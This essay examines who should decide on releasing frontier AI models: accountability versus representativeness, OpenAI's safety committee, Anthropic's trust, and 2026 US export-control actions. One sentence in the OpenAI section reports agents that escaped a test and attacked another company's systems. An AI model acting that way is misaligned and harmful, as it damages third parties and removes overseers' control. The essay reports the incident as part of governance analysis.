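# Small and accountable or broad and representative: who should decide on AI deployment

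## What do representativeness and accountability mean when a body decides on AI deployment?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before such a model reaches users, and again if something goes wrong afterwards, someone has to decide whether to release, delay, restrict or withdraw it. The company that built the model usually makes this deployment decision, though governments sometimes step in. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have each given small bodies a direct or indirect role in it. Some people who work on AI governance want the decision made by a few identifiable people who will have to explain it later, while others want a broad body that reflects the people the model will affect. "Accountable" and "representative" are both used as praise in this debate, which is hard to follow until the two words are defined.

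In a hypothetical case, a company has finished a model that its customers are waiting for. In testing, the model sometimes got through the early stages of a break-in at a simulated water utility. The testers disagree about whether it could do the same at a real one. Two think the simulation was too easy, and a third thinks the model would have gone further with more time. A competitor will probably release a similar model within weeks. Someone has to decide whether to deploy the model, delay it or not deploy it at all.

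*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes more than three possible answers. The company could release the model gradually, open it only to approved users, or host it on its own servers so that nobody else has a copy. It could add safeguards and retest until the risk looks acceptable. It could also halt the release, recall a model already on the market, or keep the model for its own staff. The most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases. Only some of these decisions can be reversed, because a company can switch off a model it hosts but can't get back the weights, the files of numbers that make up the model, once people have downloaded them.

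### Answering for a decision

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) complained that the word "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, and proposed a narrow definition for studying the European Union's institutions. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

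Suppose the five executives on the company's release board approved the water-utility model. To call them accountable, we must be able to say who answers (the board, its chair, each member), to whom (the directors, a court, a regulator, fellow engineers, the public), for what (the reading of the tests, the choice of safeguards, the haste) and why they have to, since a statute binds more tightly than a voluntary promise. We must also be able to say what could happen to them if their explanation is poor. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition of accountability, because without them the board is only supplying information. The consequence can be a fine, a forced resignation or public disgrace, and those who hear the explanation need not be the ones who impose it. For example, an audit office may expose waste that only a parliament can punish. Similarly, an outside tester with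 no power over the company can still be part of an accountability arrangement if the findings go to somebody who has such power.

Neither transparency nor consultation meets the definition of accountability, though both are often mistaken for it. Publishing the test results is transparency. It gives a forum information to use, but no particular forum has to examine it. Asking the public before the release is consultation, which may make the decision better or more legitimate, but nobody is yet justifying the decision or risking consequences for it.

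In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to frontier AI. They want every consequential decision to leave a record of the evidence, the objections and the decider, who should be a person rather than a committee or a job title. Such a record makes the person answerable, but if the record can change nothing, they write, "the name is decoration". They also warn that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, like the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Someone who will suffer for an attack on a water utility, but never for keeping a useful model off the market, has a reason to refuse deployment whatever the tests show. They propose judging the decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time, which they concede reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. They argue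 from governance theory and from analogy with older institutions, such as bank supervision, and acknowledge that the theory does not establish that their measures will work. Three of them develop tools for this kind of decision review.

Accountability in this sense also comes after the act. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes it from checks and balances for that reason. An executive's veto is a check because it prevents an act, while impeachment is accountability because it judges one. (Bovens draws the line a little differently and counts a forum's power to block a decision among the possible consequences.) The prospect of judgement can still deter people beforehand. When the decision is whether to make a model's weights public, accountability can do little beyond deterrence, since later censure can't bring the weights back. A body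 that makes irreversible decisions therefore needs somebody who can stop it in advance, however accountable it is afterwards.

Outsiders often cannot easily tell who contributed what to a group's decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can respond in four ways. It can hold the organisation liable as a whole. It can hold the person at the top responsible, who takes the blame and deals with subordinates in private. It can treat every member as answerable for everything, which seems fair only in special circumstances, such as in a small collegiate body like a cabinet. Or it can judge each member by their own part, as a medical tribunal judges a doctor. Bovens thinks individual judgement is the most morally adequate approach. For a release board, it would require a record of who argued and voted for what. So a group can, in principle, be held accountable for its decisions.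 Whether people feel less responsible in groups, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, is a question for experiments.

### Standing for other people

Discussions of representation commonly start from Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967), whose distinctions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. One person can represent others because they authorised it, typically by an election. One can represent others by resembling them in background, experience or interests, which Pitkin calls descriptive representation. And one can represent others by acting for them, that is, by advancing their interests. (Pitkin also has a symbolic sense, in which a representative is an emblem of a group. It matters less for a body that takes decisions.)

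A delegate can be chosen by residents, resemble them or protect their interests without doing the other two. The residents who drink the utility's water could elect a retired software executive to the release board. A lottery could instead give the seat to a nurse from the town whom none of them chose. An engineer from another country, whom the residents neither chose nor resemble, might protect them better than the executive or the nurse. Anyone who calls a board representative should therefore say in which sense, because each sense has a different test. For example, a proper election shows that the delegate holds the seat rightfully, but not how well the delegate will use it.

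Pitkin thought that resemblance and accountability conflict, and wrote that descriptive representation leaves "no room for representation as accountability". The nurse holds the seat for being a nurse from the town, which nobody can do badly or be asked to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies. Anne Phillips argues that people from excluded groups put on the agenda interests that others had overlooked. Jane Mansbridge defends resemblance as a contingent good, worth having where a group mistrusts outsiders or where its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has fully worked them out yet. Many people's interests in a new AI model fit that description. Iris Marion Young cautions that one representative cannot speak for a whole group, since a Latino representative, for example, may end up speaking for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian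 ones. This problem would be especially severe for a release board with a single "public member".

Mansbridge also questions how much people should rely on punishment to keep representatives accountable. If people can find a representative who already wants what they want, choosing carefully at the start may take less effort than monitoring and punishing later. Such a representative still owes them reasons, and sanctions remain possible but matter less. On this view, a board whose members are hard to dismiss could still work, but that depends almost entirely on who picked them.

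### The supposed trade-off

People have long suspected that no body can be both very representative and very accountable. In *Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued against dividing the executive power of the United States among several people or subjecting a single executive to a council. Hamilton wrote that plurality tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". When the members accuse one another, the public cannot tell whom to blame, so no one faces censure or punishment.

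Grant and Keohane set out the theory behind this view, which they call the delegation model. It holds that power-holders should answer to those who entrusted them with power. When people delegate a decision, they know whom to blame for it, and they can judge it without being implicated in it. A broad body weakens both advantages. Suppose an assembly that mirrored the public had approved the water-utility model, and an attack followed. Blame would be hard to assign among so many members, and because those members resembled the public, few people outside the assembly would have the standing to blame them.

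Grant and Keohane's participation model assumes that nobody can both know and care about your interests as much as you do. Power-holders should therefore answer to the people they affect, and the model favours large assemblies whose members resemble the population. By this standard, a five-member release board can make it clear who decided and still answer to far too few people. Its members report to the directors who appointed them, and the directors report to the owners. The people in the town cannot question any of them. Grant and Keohane describe the same dispute between the World Bank and its critics. Bank officials point out that they answer to their superiors and to the states that set up the Bank, while non-governmental organisations seem to answer to nobody. The organisations reply that the Bank does not answer to the people its policies affect. Both sides want more accountability,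 but they cannot settle the dispute until they agree on who is entitled to demand it.

Much of the trade-off, then, is a dispute about what accountability requires. The board's supporters and critics can agree on how it reports and to whom, yet disagree about whether it answers to the right people. The remaining trade-off is narrower and more practical, because each member added to make the board more like the people it represents makes it somewhat harder to trace a decision to a person.

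It is unclear how much harder. The nearest evidence comes from elections, where districts with many seats tend to represent voters' preferences accurately, and districts with one seat tend to produce governments that voters can hold to account. Carey and Hix (2011), in *The electoral sweet spot*, argued that the trade-off is not one for one, and that a country with a low to moderate number of seats per district can get most of the accuracy while giving up less of the accountability. Labbé St-Vincent, Blais and Pilet (2016) tested this in laboratory experiments in Brussels and Montreal, using proportionality and the number of parties as measures. Good results on both were slightly more likely in moderately sized districts, but still unlikely. Parties competing for seats differ greatly from a board reading test results, so this evidence suggests at most that the trade-off may vary with the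 design.

### Four choices in one word

"Small" and "broad" each combine four choices that a designer can make separately: how many members the body has, how they get their seats, what voting rule they use, and whether their decisions are binding.

How much a body's size affects its representativeness depends on how its members are selected. If organisers fill nine seats by a simple lottery, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has about a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of getting no seat. With a hundred seats, that chance is negligible. But if the chief executive picks the members, even a hundred of them may not resemble the population. Organisers can also make a nine-member body much more representative by reserving seats for particular groups.

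Even when a body's size stays fixed, the voting rule changes how much each member's vote matters. A member is pivotal if their vote changes the outcome, given how the others vote. Suppose nine people vote on releasing a model, and each of the other eight has a 90 per cent chance of voting yes, independently of the rest. Under majority rule, the ninth member is pivotal only if the eight split evenly, which happens less than once in two hundred votes. If a single no stops the release, the ninth member is pivotal whenever the other eight all vote yes, which happens about 43 per cent of the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where every station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. Many people take part, and anyone can see who said no. This rule needs care, though, because it protects whatever happens by default. If it applies to a proposal to withdraw a model,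 one member can keep a dangerous product on the market.

Suzanne Dovi's distinction between attendance, voice and voting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, helps to check whether a body has binding power. Its members can attend and speak at length without having any institutional say in the outcome, in which case the body is advisory. Whoever settles the matter after hearing from them is the deciding body, and should answer questions about accountability for the release.

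Size and accountability are separate choices, so a body can be small without being accountable. For example, the three founders of a private company might decide on every release, own the controlling shares, keep no minutes and take no questions. Everyone would know whom to blame, but the founders would face no consequences. Real companies can also have a small committee without making anyone answerable for each risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 90 per cent for having a management-level risk committee, which was a board of four senior officers. It gave the same company zero for naming an owner for each key risk, because it found no mention of one.

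A company could set up a council of 150 members and promise to obey its majority vote on every release. It could fill the seats by inviting its largest business customers, nearly all of them software firms in two countries. The council would be large and its votes binding, but nobody from the town with the water utility would have a seat, have voted for a member, or have any reason to think the members were looking after the town's interests.

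## Do the small bodies inside AI companies answer for release decisions?

Suppose OpenAI had built the model that got partway into the simulated water utility. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, an internal Safety Advisory Group would review the case first. The group would assess how someone could use the model to do harm, whether the model had crossed one of the framework's thresholds for dangerous capability, and whether the planned safeguards were good enough. The group can only make recommendations, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee makes the decision, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (2026). The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, can then intervene and even stop the release.

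Press accounts disagree about who makes the final decision on releases. Stokel-Walker says Altman does, while Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* gives the SSC "final authority." Each is partly right, because Altman cannot release a model over the committee's objection, and the committee cannot release one that Altman wants to hold back. Either can therefore block a release, so after a bad one there would be reason to ask both why Altman approved it and why the committee let it through.

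### What California obtained

The SSC's powers rest largely on an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorney general could have objected because the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California, but agreed not to in return for written commitments (California Attorney General, 2025).

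Under the agreement, the SSC can require the company to reduce a risk by any means up to halting a release, even where the company's own thresholds would permit the release. In the water-utility case, the SSC can therefore hold the model back because the testers disagree, without first settling whether the model meets the threshold. The agreement also promises the committee a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and must receive the information that goes to the directors.

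The agreement also limits what the company's directors may consider on safety and security issues. They may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule covers the members of the SSC. A director who voted to release the water-utility model because customers were waiting to pay for it would be breaking the company's charter. But a director who cared mainly about revenue could still defend the release in terms of the mission, by arguing that a competitor's less careful model was weeks away and that humanity would be better off if OpenAI's arrived first.

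The attorney general comes close to being a forum, in Bovens's sense, for the SSC. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. A court in San Francisco settles disputes over the agreement, and neither side can end the agreement alone. These terms make it much stronger than a voluntary promise. Still, the attorney general supervises a charity and does not review models. OpenAI must give notice before it significantly changes the SSC's authority, but no clause requires it to report when the SSC delays a release or allows one despite doubts.

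### The board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to use a much larger power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The board was small, its members were publicly known, and it had the legal authority to dismiss him. Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed hard for a reversal. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him soon left the board.

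No court or regulator overruled the directors. But the company depended on people who could quit and on money that could go elsewhere, and the directors could counter neither threat. Their legal right to decide gave them little power once nearly everyone whose cooperation they needed had refused to accept the decision.

The episode is weaker evidence about release decisions than people often assume. An independent review found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, so the board was not trying to stop a model. Employees might accept a six-week product delay far more easily than the loss of a popular chief executive. The directors also gave the public very little explanation. Two and a half years later, former board members testified in a lawsuit that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026). A fuller account at the time might have won the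 board some allies.

The directors were held accountable, since they made a decision, gave a thin explanation and lost their seats. The problem, under Grant and Keohane's participation model, is that they were judged by employees and investors, who had a great deal to lose if the company collapsed. The rest of humanity, for whose benefit the nonprofit exists, could not take part on either side.

### What the committee has done with its powers

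The SSC's membership and authority have changed since then. When Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024, OpenAI listed Altman as a member, so the chief executive sat on the committee that was supposed to review his decisions. Altman left the following month, when the nonprofit board gave the committee its present authority, and Kolter became its chair.

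Most of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from a few sentences of testimony that Kolter gave in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and that many other times its requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying a release. He added that the committee had met no pushback.

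This is real evidence that the SSC has some influence over releases. A small body with a veto used it, or at least requested delays, and the company complied. But Kolter did not publicly name the models or say how long the delays lasted or why the committee wanted them. His testimony would fit two delays of a few days over missing paperwork or two delays of several months over a serious danger. This lack of detail also makes the absence of pushback hard to interpret. It may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, while the agreement lets the committee require them. Altman has apparently never refused, so nobody outside the company knows what would happen if he did.

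The most detailed criticism comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public. In its September 2026 report, the campaign credits the committee with the delays but asks whether it can do the job. The SSC's members are part-time directors. There is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money, and at the time of the report it had no chief executive. A member who wants to challenge the Safety Advisory Group's reading of a cyber test must therefore either do the technical work alone or ask the company's staff for help. Kolter has the expertise to do the work, but one person who also teaches cannot redo the tests of a frontier model. The agreement obliges the company to lend the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs,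 but OpenAI has not published what it provides.

The nearest thing to a reply from OpenAI on the point about staff came from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked in the same trial whether the nonprofit had people working on AI safety research, Taylor said that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten what they agreed to. That reading is a little harsh, since the question was about research and a committee can oversee safety without running a laboratory. But it is odd for the nonprofit's chair to describe it that way when it can halt the company's products.

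Until September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the company. This is worse for accountability than an ordinary conflict of interest because it merges the actor with the forum. If the nonprofit's directors want the company's directors to explain a release, most of them have to question themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but says of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. The agreement requires yearly training to remind such directors that their duty is to the mission, but this seems unlikely to help much.

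OpenAI has since moved some way towards its critics. The agreement gave it a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. Christiano also joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The foundation says that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano plausibly fits that description, since he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment adds expertise and a second independent voice, but it adds no staff and leaves the rest of the nonprofit's board unchanged.

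OpenAI has done less to address secrecy than any other criticism. It has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It also hasn't said what counts as a "safety and security" issue, which determines both when the company needs the committee's approval and when directors must ignore profit. If the company classed the water-utility release as a pricing decision with a security aspect, an outsider could not tell whether it had broken a rule. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test and attacked another company's systems, but outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures that led up to it.

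Judging a release decision also requires a standard, and the *Preparedness Framework* is out of date. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release that the thresholds allow. It also specified no safeguards for models at the highest level of danger, "critical". OpenAI had meant to write those before a model reached that level, but it rated its Astra model critical for cyber operations while they were still unwritten. In August the company announced that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. In May it had also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. According to Not For Private Gain, this second framework is the weaker one. It leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities and mostly doesn't cover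 models that only OpenAI's own staff use. Yet it is the one OpenAI can be penalized for breaking under California's law.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to choose the people who oversee management, rather than giving a committee a veto over releases. The trust has five seats for trustees, who may not hold equity in the company. Anthropic says it wanted to give its directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the public benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a legal account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

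Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, reports that the trust now has the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors, four of the seven. The seven co-founders hold a different special share through their own company. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Neither share has economic value, and issuing new stock doesn't dilute the founders' votes. Public shareholders hold the remaining 49.9 per cent, and the filing warns that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

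Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among public shareholders. The founders' share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share does not expire. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company while they stay, and that the trust will run it once enough of them have left.

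Anthropic's trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but for about five months it did not have one because it had left a seat empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) counted the board in early October, shortly before the filing. The trust had elected three directors and had not filled its fourth seat since a resignation in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and an investors' representative. The rules then in force let the chief executive break ties, so the trust's directors would have lost a vote if the other three had all opposed them.

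The trust was also short of a member, with four trustees as of late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. Richard Fontaine heads a national-security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July (Anthropic, 2026), and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. The company's filing describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like a safety body. Four people with these backgrounds could probably tell whether the chief executive was being evasive, but they might find it much harder to tell whether a test of the water-utility model had been too easy.

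The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee. But a trustee who may later want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its executives, and a ban on owning shares does not remove that reason.

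### Who could overrule the trustees

The trustees' power over the board is only as secure as the terms for removing it, and for years the public could not see those terms. The online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Loops later searched the company's certificate of incorporation for a way to bypass the trust and found none that worked without the trust's consent. Loops inferred that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

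Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust, but only if they are joined by the employees, who hold a class of stock that votes on certain limited matters. Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as very difficult, since several parties would have to agree. This gives some protection against a chief executive acting on a whim, but less in a case like that of November 2023, when founders and staff at OpenAI were largely on the same side against the overseers. OpenAI's employees got their way by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's may be able to do so by voting.

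The trustees answer to hardly anyone. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". As with the careful selection that Mansbridge favours, a bad choice is difficult to undo. Legal scholars whose paper Fortune reported call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The scholars warn that such guardians may harm investors and also cause the outcomes they were appointed to prevent. OpenAI's nonprofit at least answers to an attorney general under a written agreement. In Anthropic's case, Delaware law allows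 sufficiently large stockholders to sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit, but it gives no such right to the people in the town with the water utility.

### Who releases a model at Anthropic

None of this settles who would decide on the water-utility model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They exert influence by choosing directors and giving advice. Stokel-Walker could not find a clear answer in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board.

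The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, is more informative, though Anthropic has since revised it. It left the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust before acting. Under that version, the trust was at most an advisory body. It did have an unusually strong remedy, since it could replace the directors who had failed to restrain the two officers, but this would be slow and would come only after the release.

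Anthropic's directors also have different legal duties from OpenAI's. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company affects and its public purpose. An Anthropic director could therefore lawfully count the revenue lost by holding back the water-utility model, provided that the other interests were given proper weight, while an OpenAI director could not. Outsiders see too little of either board's reasoning to tell whether OpenAI's stricter rule leads to different decisions.

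Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* said that when a Google model reached a warning threshold, corporate bodies would review and approve the response plan. It gave three councils as examples, including an AGI Safety Council. This leaves unclear which council would handle a particular model and who would vote. OpenAI's framework, with its named chief executive and committee chair, makes it clearer whom to question.

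Anthropic announced its most conspicuous decision of 2026 under one person's name. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that also proposed legislation for the whole industry. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making models more capable.

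Two of the three measures are deployment decisions, including the 14-day wait, which counts because it restricts internal use. The training delay is not. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the securities filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The company then slowed down modestly anyway, and investors who disliked this had no votes to stop it. This is the best case for concentrated control, because someone could quickly accept a commercial cost, say so in public and give reasons.

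The same concentration of authority would have let Amodei announce the opposite. Publishing an essay is also not the same as answering to a forum, because the author chooses which questions to address. The byline shows who speaks for a decision, but not who else had to agree to it. The harder decision, still to come, is whether the filters have improved enough for releases to resume. If the division of labour in the 2024 policy still holds, Amodei will make that decision too, together with the scaling officer, and the trustees will hear about it before the model is released.

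## What happens when a government office decides alone?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, rather than Anthropic, decided whether the public could use two of the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter about the models, and within ninety minutes the public had lost access to both worldwide. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that made it voluntary for companies to show new models to the government.

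### The June order

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a voluntary framework for developers and a classified set of tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. The tests would have a threshold above which officials would call a model a "covered frontier model". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the framework in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under it, the company that built the water-utility model could ask officials whether the model was covered. If it was, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before other outsiders received it, and could help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. These might be the firms that write software for water utilities, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had the model.

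The framework outlined in the order did not let officials forbid the release afterwards. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in which Trump stated that the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. The law firm King & Spalding reported that the White House went further in a social media post, denying that it was conducting any oversight of AI models.

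An essay in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system through the order, because the order invoked no statute and courts would quickly block a permit scheme without one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that a mandatory system would need a government test that can tell when a model has become dangerous, so the order had started building such a system while ruling it out. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department had found a legal way to make a binding decision without relying on the order.

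### The letter to Anthropic

The department used export-control law, which governs the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the two models, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

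Lutnick's signature shows who decided, but the reasons are much harder to establish. The government did not publish the letter, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to rely on Anthropic's statement that it cited "national security authorities". Thomas and colleagues link the government's closer watch on new models to a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse them. That is a serious reason to restrict a model, but it does not explain why officials acted against these two models on that day.

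Few people seem to have been consulted. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer does not rule out informal calls to other agencies. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed in a lawsuit to obtain the government's records.

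Officials restored access to the models in stages, starting with Mythos 5 for a limited set of trusted partners. They did not publish the partners' names or how they had qualified. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to safeguards that Anthropic had added. But in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. A competitor would have learned very little from the episode about how to avoid the same treatment.

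Anthropic would have had plausible grounds for a challenge. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control rules a strained fit for access to a model. People who use a hosted model don't receive its weights. They can get outputs, but these don't exist until the model generates them, and the department had previously said that this kind of potential access does not count as releasing technology. A Biden administration rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented.

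However, the available ways to bring such a challenge were poor. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the judicial review that federal agencies ordinarily face, and the department's regulations generally send appeals to the undersecretary, who works for the secretary who signed the letter. A company can still argue in court that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but the controls lasted only 18 days, and a full ruling would probably have come after they ended.

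### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still subject to controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman wrote that the company did this "at the request of the US government" and had been planning an open launch. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI also said that it did not think this sort of government access process "should become the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to a wider release. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

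The government appears to have gotten GPT-5.6 restricted without issuing an order. OpenAI formally made the decision and could have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, so refusing would have been a considerable risk. This arrangement is worse for accountability than Lutnick's letter, because if the restriction had turned out to be a mistake, OpenAI could have said that the government asked for it and the government could have said that OpenAI agreed.

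Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner had published in August with the Center for American Progress, makes the argument at length. Conner argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but that together the steps let the administration set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when everyone else may have it. In Conner's view, the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every later developer, so the administration no longer had to attach a threat to a "voluntary" request.

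The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that opposes Trump, but people who usually favour lighter regulation reached much the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) said that events had confirmed its author's prediction of an involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

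The description fits the largest American developers well. Anthropic needed a licence, and OpenAI waited for permission. The system's reach beyond them is less certain, because there have been only two cases, both in one month, and no outsider knows what would happen to a developer that declined to take part. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, and does not clearly define which of them count as state of the art.

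The word "licensing" suggests clearer rules and more recourse than the American federal system offers. A drug company that applies for approval knows which tests it must pass and can contest a refusal. The European Commission's AI Office and the American states that regulate frontier models also work from published laws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American system the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and applied after the fact, but agrees with Anthropic that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

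### A seven-page document

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through a draft on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The day before, an unnamed White House official had told reporters that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Firms outside the meeting therefore had to decide whether to volunteer for a process they had not seen.

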